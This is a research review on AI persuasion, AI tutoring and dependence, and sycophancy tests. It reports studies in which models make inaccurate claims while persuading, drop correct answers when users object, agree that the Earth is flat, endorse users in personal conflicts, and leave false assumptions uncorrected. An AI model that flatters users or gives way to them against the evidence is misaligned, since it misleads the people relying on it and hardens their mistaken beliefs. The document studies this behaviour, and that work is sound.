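Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven false claims instead of about one, and more than three times as many true ones.

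The false claims may be a by-product of requiring these AIs to keep producing facts, rather than what makes them persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both political studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that an AI under this demand will "eventually" use up the good facts and add some worse ones to fill the quota.

Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The comparison across all their conditions is better evidence. The number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims, so a false claim seems to persuade no better than a true one. There is also no sign that listeners noticed which claims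 were false.

Greater persuasiveness does not always come with lower accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open-source models to imitate earlier successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness did not change. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises when developers or users push a model to persuade without also requiring it to be accurate.

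The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, used AIs that campaigned for candidates in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and an AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. It also reports that the AIs moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. A researcher quoted in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* suggests that the AI had less to add in the US because Americans had already heard more about their candidates. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

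As in the conspiracy experiments, the AIs became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The researchers had told the AIs to stay factual, and most of the AIs' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Gordon Pennycook, another of the researchers, notes that people on the right also share more inaccurate information on social media. If models pick up such differences from their training text, telling them to be truthful will help only as far as they can distinguish true claims from false ones.

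Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They were still influenced, just as conspiracy believers changed their minds even when they knew the AI's aim.

### A conversational manner

The way an AI delivers false information can also make it more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a wrong answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

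People found the wrong information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a conversational style weakening people's usual expectation that machines lack human intuition. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, an AI's efforts to build rapport made no detectable difference to how much belief fell. Participants in that study already had a view and received a detailed case against it. Someone who asks a single health question has less to judge the answer by, so style may matter more.

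Since everyone received a wrong answer, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style worsens discernment or simply raises trust in all information.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had a button they could click to verify the information, some had to click it before going on, and the rest had neither icon nor button. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with. The icon alone made no difference, which suggests that a permanent notice about AI mistakes does little to protect people.

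Across all four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were persuaded more, whether it argued for or against the conspiracy theory. Frequent AI users were persuaded less. Political views made no reliable difference.

### What looks like evidence

Bayes' rule shows why listeners have so little protection. Suppose a woman is 50 per cent sure of the chemtrail theory, and an AI tells her that a laboratory has found an unusual metal in rainwater under flight paths. Suppose also that an honest speaker would have an 80 per cent chance of having such a finding to report if the theory were true, and 20 per cent if it were false. If she is certain the AI is honest, her confidence should rise to 80 per cent.

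If the AI would make the claim whether or not it was true, she has learned nothing and should stay at 50 per cent. If she thinks the two kinds of AI are equally likely, the chance of hearing the claim is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if the theory is true, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it is false. Her confidence should then rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. How far she should move depends heavily on which kind of AI she thinks she is talking to, and the conversation gives her little help in judging that.

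Participants in the conspiracy experiments were told in the consent form that the information might not be accurate. Their beliefs still moved as far towards a theory when the AI argued for it as away from it when the AI argued against it. So the finding that debunking works mainly through facts does not show that people can tell good evidence from bad. They follow what looks like evidence, and in the debunking experiments this led them towards the truth because the AI's claims were nearly all accurate and the theories were nearly all false.

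People can look things up after the conversation, and a search may expose an invented laboratory result. Paltering, or misleading with true statements, is harder to catch this way. Someone who looks up MK-Ultra will find that it was real, and may trust the AI more as a result.

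## Whether people judge better on their own afterwards

People who follow whatever looks like evidence would be safer if they could check claims for themselves. A conversation with an AI could help in three ways. The belief under discussion may stay corrected, as conspiracy beliefs largely did for two months. Related beliefs may also become more accurate. Or the person may get better at judging new claims without help. A belief can stay corrected even if the person's ability to judge new claims doesn't improve.

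### A month of checking news with an AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) looked for the third kind of improvement over a month. Their 67 participants, from the United States and Britain, judged whether news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with an image, and AI had generated the fakes. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. The model searched the web, argued against wrong judgments and supported right ones. Participants then judged new items alone.

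Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from fake items that people took to be real.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. The evidence for this is weaker when accuracy is measured before people use the AI again. At the start of the last session, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, but this difference could be due to chance (plausible range: 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher). A lasting loss of skill should have shown up in this measure too. The larger decline, measured just after people had used the AI, may partly reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on it. Accuracy did not improve on either measure.

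The study had no group that did the same task without an AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session could also explain the decline. The sample was small, and 38 of the original 105 participants dropped out or failed attention checks. Each session had only four new items, so one mistake lowered a person's score by 25 points.

The choice of test items also limits the result. Spotting an AI-made image can depend on noticing odd shadows or lighting, which doesn't help someone judge a claim about vaccines or taxes. The researchers also removed six of their 55 items because the AI had misjudged them. Participants therefore practised with an unusually reliable assistant and had more reason to depend on it than they would elsewhere.

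About a quarter of participants were sceptical of the AI at first but came to feel that it was teaching them, although the group as a whole had not improved. People whose AI asked more guiding questions did somewhat better alone afterwards on fake items (correlation 0.29). However, the researchers tested many such correlations, and guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the AI conversations (0.46). The AI may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

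### Practice with and without an AI

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison groups that the month-long study lacked. Its 961 American participants judged claims about politics, health and international affairs. One group explored the evidence with an AI that guided them through steps such as checking the source. Another read a verdict and evidence that the AI had prepared. A third group checked the claims with their usual websites or tools, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without help.

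| Group | Accuracy in the first session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Guided exploration with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Ready verdict from AI | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both AI groups judged claims far more accurately than the news group at first, but were no better on new claims later. They also lost most of their advantage on the claims they had already checked, as their accuracy fell from about 85 to 58 per cent, compared with 49 per cent in the news group. The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted much better, perhaps because people remember a correction more easily when it answers their own reasons for a belief.

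The own-search group's score is weak evidence that practising without an AI teaches more. The researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 45.8 per cent of its members returned, compared with 67 to 75 per cent of the other groups, and those who returned may have been more able or more motivated.

The results from the two AI groups provide no evidence that people learn more from being guided than from being given a verdict. The comparison may not be purely between asking and telling, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the guided version also ended with a verdict.

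Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues found in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) that a Socratic chatbot that gave a verdict at the end had only a brief effect. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions. The chatbot asked its users to compare the image with the caption, check the source and weigh the evidence. Immediately afterwards, they scored 0.097 standard deviations higher on discernment than people who received no correction. Links to sources and a written explanation had no detectable effect on discernment.

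A week later, the chatbot's advantage was gone. Jaidka and colleagues see signs that the chatbot even made people in India worse at judging claims it had never discussed. But the decline across all three countries could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), and most of it is the loss of the initial gain.

A simpler approach is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, while others had to look at the evidence and judge each claim before seeing the AI's answer. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI. Those who had judged first did no better, and their odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times those of people who had seen the AI's answer first (plausible range 0.62 to 1.00).

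### Where questions have taught a skill

Questions may teach more when the subject has a method learners can reuse. Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025), in *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, give an example from programming. A student wants to average two numbers and square the result, but writes the average as x + y / 2, believing the computer adds before it divides. For 1 and 3, the student expects an average of 2 and a final result of 4.

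The tutor asks what the program actually returns, and the student finds 6.25. The tutor then asks what number the program must have squared. The answer is 2.5, so the computer must have worked out 3 / 2 before adding 1. The student has refuted the belief about the order of operations.

This is Socratic refutation with a firmer premise than Socrates usually had, because the student cannot reasonably reject the number on the screen. Al-Hossami and Bunescu had language models plan such lessons, and another model judged up to 91 per cent of the plans correct. That score doesn't measure what students learn from the plans.

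LFTutor, the AI tutor for recognising bad arguments, teaches a skill closer to judging disputed claims. According to *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, it divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. If someone argues that a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals, LFTutor might ask for evidence that the friend had harmed the candidate's work, or challenge the assumption that a friend's conduct reflects on the candidate. Twenty people who tried LFTutor rated it above ordinary language models, but the ratings do not measure whether anyone became better at spotting bad arguments.

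Unlike the experiments on Plato's square, *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) measured learning and compared questions with explanations. The participants were 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for the dimensions of a fenced field. They practised on three similar problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, a second saw the answer with an explanation, and a third saw the answer with an explanation that included comments on their own mistake. The fourth group worked with an AI tutor that asked questions and gave the answer only if they had not found it after six replies.

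The tutor led people to the right answer after 64 per cent of their mistakes. On harder versions of the practised problems, the tutored group scored 54 per cent, compared with 48 and 42 per cent in the explanation groups and 41 per cent in the group that saw only the answer. The tutored group's advantage over the explanation groups was 0.24 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit.

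The tutored group practised for 13 minutes and the other groups for about seven, so the tutored group might have gained as much from extra problems instead. It did no better than the others on two further types of problem. Everyone took the test straight after practising. The tutored group also felt better prepared than the explanation groups by 0.52 standard deviations, about twice its actual advantage.

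### Tutors that hold back the answer

Over longer use, students may let the AI do the work. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a high school mathematics trial, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some students practised with an unrestricted chatbot and others with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers. According to Trattner, the unrestricted chatbot improved students' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without AI, compared with students who had never had the chatbot. The hints largely prevented this harm. But Asher and colleagues point out that students with the hint-giving tutor learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes.

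*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) adds to the concern about dependence. In its mathematics and reading experiments, people did worse alone and gave up more easily after brief help from an AI.

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added study modes to their assistants, in which the AI leads users towards an answer with questions and hints. Users can still switch back to ordinary answers. The closest long-term evidence comes from Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, a similar tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. According to a summary by Asher and colleagues, Khanmigo raised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without generative AI.

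Students used Khanmigo in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Such low use would be a greater problem for a tool meant to correct mistaken beliefs. A student who gets a sum wrong usually finds out, but someone with a mistaken belief about vaccines may see no reason to open a study mode.

Teachers can build AI into a course instead of waiting for students to seek it out. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors create AI tools for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). On exams taken without AI, the classes that started at once scored 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher than those that waited. Many of the tools were coaches that asked Socratic questions, but others offered simulations, practice problems or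 help with finding course material, so the trial cannot show whether questioning caused the gain. Getting the AI to hold back answers was also difficult. One instructor rewrote its instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions.

AI assistants may not need to refuse to give answers to help people do better on their own. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners could get a complete solution whenever they asked. Those who received feedback designed to help them regulate their use of the AI asked for fewer solutions and did better alone afterwards, but a reward had neither effect.

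It is much less clear whether such gains extend to critical thinking in general. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a university statistics course that used an AI set up to question students Socratically. The students showed no gain on a standard test of critical thinking, but there were only 14 of them, so the study could have missed any gain that wasn't very large. The students mostly used the AI to confirm what they already thought.

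### Correcting now or teaching for later

These findings suggest that telling people the answer corrects more mistakes now, but asking questions teaches them more for later. Telling is most useful when people lack a fact, as in the trivia experiment. But in the first session of *Althea*, guided exploration did as well as giving people a verdict.

The evidence for asking questions comes mainly from mathematics. In the experiments on judging claims, neither questions nor an initial judgment produced a detectable lasting advantage. One likely reason is that the method for solving one fence problem also works on the next, whereas the facts that settle a claim about vaccines don't help with a claim about taxes. The habit of checking and comparing sources does carry over, but a single session offers little practice in it.

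Dependence on an AI is not always a problem. Trattner points out that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. But an AI, unlike a calculator, can argue persuasively for a false claim, and someone who relies on it to judge claims may have no other way to notice the error.

No known study compares telling with asking over several months and measures both whether corrections last and how well the same people judge claims without help. Rani and colleagues followed people for a month but tested only one kind of AI, and the other experiments on judging claims ended after seven to ten days. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes to compare a tutor that withholds answers with one that explains and with no tutor. Students would take a test without AI two weeks later, but it would cover course material, not disputed claims.

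Trattner's proposed design comes closer. It would randomly assign people to see an AI's answer first, to judge the evidence before seeing the answer, to practise without AI, or to do something unrelated. Everyone would later judge new claims, some true and some false, without AI. To measure the trade-off, researchers would also need to include an AI that only asks questions, retest the beliefs that people had discussed, and follow participants for months.

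## Tests of whether AI models correct users or give way

In the debunking experiments, researchers told the model which false belief to argue against. Users of ordinary chat assistants give no such instruction, and often don't realise that one of their beliefs is in doubt. Researchers have therefore tested what models do when nobody tells them to disagree, and the results are much less encouraging. Models that answer a question correctly often drop the answer when the user objects, or fail to correct a mistake about the same fact when it appears inside another request.

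### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually go on to train it on people's preferences, in three steps:

1. People known as raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
3. Developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher.

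Suppose a father writes that sugar makes children unable to concentrate and asks which snacks to ban before homework. One reply lists the snacks, while another explains that the belief is a myth. A rater who shares the belief, or has no time to check it, may prefer the list. If raters choose the agreeable reply 60 per cent of the time, the reward model will learn to score it slightly higher.

The third step can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency, because developers train the assistant to get high scores rather than to copy the raters' 60:40 split. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, raised to a power that grows as the penalty weakens. If the original model gave the agreeable reply 10 per cent of the time, a power of 1 raises this to 14 per cent,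 and a power of 10 to about 86 per cent.

This example allows only two replies and assumes that raters never learn the truth. In practice, raters also reward accuracy when they notice an error, so the pressure to agree should be strongest when raters share the mistake or cannot easily check it.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early evidence of sycophancy in 2023. They tested five leading assistants, which, according to Furze's *Synthetic Sycophants*, judged the same work very differently depending on whether the user seemed proud of it or dissatisfied with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, cite earlier research showing that training on preferences can make models more helpful but less accurate. In their own experiments, they found that sycophancy can also increase without such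 training.

### Warmer models and mistakes mentioned in passing

In the journal version of that work, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote replies from real conversations in a friendlier style, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the friendlier replies. The training used no ratings and did not directly reward agreement.

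The researchers asked the original and the warmer models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Sometimes they added a wrong belief to the question, so that a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London. This is a common test for sycophancy because the user neither argues nor asks the model to agree.

On plain questions, the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user mentioned a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points, and when the user also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1. About two-thirds of the 11-point gap was therefore present without any belief to agree with, so the training made the models less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic. (The paper's abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions range from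 4.9 to 8.6.)

The gap widened to 11.9 points when a user sounded sad but stated no belief, and narrowed to 5.2 points when a user expressed admiration for the model. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The warmer model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

The warmer models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training had not damaged their abilities in general. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The researchers suspect that friendly language in human writing tends to go with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns to sound friendly also learns to avoid contradicting people. They acknowledge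 that the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than tone.

Just asking a model to be warm can have a similar effect. In the 2025 version of the study, a system prompt with the same instructions raised errors by up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief, though less consistently than training did.

Deep canvassing and motivational interviewing both rely on a warm manner, but rapport did not detectably help the AI in *Just the Facts*. Designers who add warmth to an AI meant to correct beliefs may therefore make it less accurate without making its corrections more persuasive. Warmth might still help by getting people to start the conversation.

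*Check My Work?* (2025) found that when students asked for help, models tended to switch to whichever answer the student mentioned, right or wrong. The researchers warn that by confirming what students already think, such tools may speed up learning for those who know the material and reinforce the misunderstandings of those who don't.

### When the user disputes a correct answer

In November 2026, University College London and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* For part of the report, researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and then offered fabricated evidence. For instance, a user might say that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change, then claim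 to be a climatologist, then cite a study that does not exist.

Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct information. Every model tested gave way, and some ended up endorsing false claims, including one about carbon dioxide.

Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports 90 per cent accuracy on neutral questions. If accuracy started at that level in the test of disagreement, a fall of 31 to 35 percentage points would leave 55 to 59 per cent of answers correct, which would mean that not every model gave way on every question.

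Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so when the user first disagreed, before offering any evidence. But the researchers always began with disagreement and tried claims of expertise and fabricated studies only on the answers that hadn't yet changed, so this figure can't show whether bare disagreement sways models more than false evidence does. To compare the tactics, researchers would need to choose at random which one to use first on each answer.

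A model should sometimes take disagreement seriously, because users are sometimes right. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and users dispute 10 per cent of its correct answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The odds that an answer is correct start at 9 to 1 and fall to 1.8 to 1 (9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5) when a user disputes it, a probability of about 64 per cent. The model should express less confidence and perhaps check its answer, but not switch. The starting odds are far higher for an established fact such as the role of carbon dioxide, so an objection given without reasons should change almost nothing.

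Fabricated evidence requires a different skill, because the model has to judge whether the evidence is any good. In the same report, even the strongest models correctly judged whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

### Pressure over several rounds

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, measured how long six older models resisted persuasion. They asked yes-or-no questions, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, claims of credibility or appeals to emotion. After each message, they asked the original question again in a separate prompt and recorded only the answer, so neither objections nor politeness in the model's other replies affected the result.

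The table gives the share of questions on which each model did not switch from the right answer to the wrong one within four messages.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 60.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.9% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 4.7% |
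| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4.3% | 1.5% |

Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. The smallest model almost always gave way, usually at the first message, but larger models were not always more resistant. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on medicine and on a third set of questions, about hate speech.

These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance because they count as a success every question on which the model did not move from right to wrong, including any it answered wrongly at the start. The low scores for medicine are still worrying, since the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95 per cent confidence.

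Asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to help them resist. After further training on examples of persuasion, GPT-4o mini resisted persuasion on 98.6 per cent of questions. Mistral improved from 35.7 to 79.3 per cent, while the Llama models remained below 14 per cent.

### False assumptions inside a practical question

People often don't state or argue for their mistaken beliefs. A teacher who thinks we use only 10 per cent of our brains may ask for exercises to unlock the other 90 per cent. To correct the teacher, the model has to notice the belief and decide to bring it up.

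In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested whether AI models correct users, using 20 myths about the brain and learning. They tested free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek from 2024 and early 2025. First they asked the models whether each myth was true. Then, with help from teachers, for each myth they wrote a practical question that took it for granted, and two raters judged whether the reply gave any hint that the assumption was wrong. The raters put each question to each model 14 times in total, always in a new chat.

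When asked directly, the models got the myths wrong 26 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for teachers in most earlier studies. When a practical question contained a myth, the models failed to point it out 51 to 66 per cent of the time. In one question, a teacher asked for resources for "visual learners", a request based on the myth that pupils learn better when teaching matches their preferred style. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Excels at Spotting Brain Myths*, all the models suggested materials without mentioning that research has refuted it.

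The researchers then added a request to correct unsupported assumptions, and the error rate fell to between 14 and 24 per cent, below the rate for direct questions. Asking for an answer grounded in scientific evidence helped only slightly. The models could evidently recognise most of the myths but did not point them out unless asked. A teacher who already suspected a false assumption could add the request, but would have little need for it.

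However, the study cannot show what other effects the request had. Every practical question contained a false assumption, even those based on true statements, which the researchers had reversed, so a model that objected to every question would have scored perfectly. Some of the objections would also have been debatable. The study's own list of true statements says that learners have preferences for how they receive information, so a helpful reader could take "visual learners" to mean pupils who like pictures.

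Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a study in which models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical medical requests, even though they had the information needed to challenge them.

### Denying that the user holds the belief

An assistant can also overcorrect, for example by disputing a true assumption or rejecting a valid objection. A less obvious form of overcorrection is to deny that someone holds a false belief when they have just said that they do.

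In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues asked models questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes, whether or not p is true. If a man says he believes that the brain shuts down during sleep, a model that answers no because the brain stays active is judging whether his belief is true instead of whether he holds it.

Across 15 models, accuracy on false beliefs was 54.4 per cent when the user held the belief and 80.7 per cent when someone else did. The models could therefore often separate a false belief from the facts, but much less reliably when the belief was the user's. This may be because training to correct misinformation leads a model to treat any false statement by a user as a request for a fact-check.

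The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. All of them had trouble acknowledging users' false beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent for true beliefs to 64.4 per cent for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

The wording is artificial, since people rarely ask what they themselves believe. A model might reasonably interpret the question as asking whether the belief is true, though a fact-check still doesn't answer the question as worded. The test may therefore overstate how often models make this mistake in ordinary conversation.

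A Socratic conversation depends on this distinction. When Laches says that courage is endurance, Socrates has to treat the definition as Laches' view so that he can compare it with Laches' other beliefs. Socrates would have no reason to test the definition if he endorsed it, and if he declared it false at once, Laches would not learn how it conflicts with his other beliefs.

Street epistemology has the same requirement, since a questioner cannot ask a woman why she is 90 per cent sure that her copper bracelet works without first accepting that she is 90 per cent sure. A therapist whose patient fears an attack by his neighbours must also discuss the fear without confirming or dismissing it, for example by acknowledging that the man thinks he is in danger and asking what he has noticed. It would be sycophantic to agree that the neighbours are plotting against him, and an overcorrection to argue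 with him before learning what his evidence is.

### Scoring both kinds of failure

A test in which the user is always wrong cannot distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. The scores Huang and colleagues report, for instance, give no credit for accepting a valid correction, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100 per cent.

Researchers could have some users dispute correct answers and others dispute wrong ones, then subtract the share of mistaken objections that a model accepts from the share of valid objections that it accepts. Studies of news measure discernment in a similar way. A model that accepts 85 per cent of valid objections and 80 per cent of mistaken ones would score only 5, and one that rejects every objection would score 0. A model that accepts 70 per cent of valid objections and 10 per cent of mistaken ones would score 60. Tests of hidden assumptions also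 need to include both practical questions whose assumptions are true and ones whose assumptions are false.

Most results for named models come from systems that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, so they do not show how the newest assistants behave. The climate report is the most recent test, but news coverage does not name the 15 models tested.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news in January 2026. The chatbots, which included ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). According to TechBriefly (2025), some prompts in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit were neutral and others assumed that the false claim was true. An overall rate from such a mixture does not measure sycophancy alone,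 because a chatbot may repeat a false claim to agree with the user or because it found the claim on an unreliable website.

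## How agreeable assistants strengthen mistaken beliefs

A model that gives in to its users does harm only if they take its agreement seriously. Evidence on whether they do comes from experiments, a mathematical model, records of real conversations and reports of individual cases. The experiments can show cause and effect, but only in conversations that last minutes. The records cover months of use but can't show what the same people would have come to believe without an AI.

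### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer. Eleven AI models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

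Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had made the AI either agreeable or not, and the agreeable version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

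The table shows how the ratings of people who got agreeable replies differed from those of people who got the other kind.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

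Neither the tone nor the label made a detectable difference to these effects. People also rated the agreeable AI's replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain the effect on making amends.

None of the experiments had a group that received no advice, so the difference of 1.03 points could mean that the agreeable AI made people surer of themselves, that the other AI made them less sure, or both. Believing you are in the right is also a moral judgment, not a factual belief. The imagined conflicts at least had a clear majority view to compare that judgment with, but the researchers heard only one side of the real ones, and some participants will have been right to think they had done nothing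 wrong.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged people had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

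People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the one that challenged them was highly biased. This makes the problem hard for users to notice.

Rathje and colleagues found that the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme, while its validation made the conversation enjoyable. This fits the finding in *Just the Facts* that persuasion comes mostly from evidence, with little from rapport. It also suggests that if a company removed the compliments from its assistant, most of the effect on opinions would remain.

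### An ordinary assistant compared with none

The experiments on personal conflicts and politics used models that researchers had made unusually agreeable or disagreeable, or had at least chosen for contrast. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that the standard models in the political experiments had no effect on attitudes. Their own experiment compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant, with much more reassuring results.

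The study's 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or what the stock market would do. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting with an AI, which was either an ordinary one or one told to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the views of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without an AI. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic AI brought people's views together less, but it did not drive them further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3 per cent had predicted that AI advice would drive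 people's views apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect an AI to favor their existing view and adjust for that bias, so its information still helps them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less often.

This is the best evidence on how an ordinary assistant affects an ordinary decision. It is less informative about established mistaken beliefs, because participants had only just read about each problem and had little reason to defend their first thought. Someone who has believed for years that vaccines cause autism already has their own evidence and may ask the assistant only for more of it.

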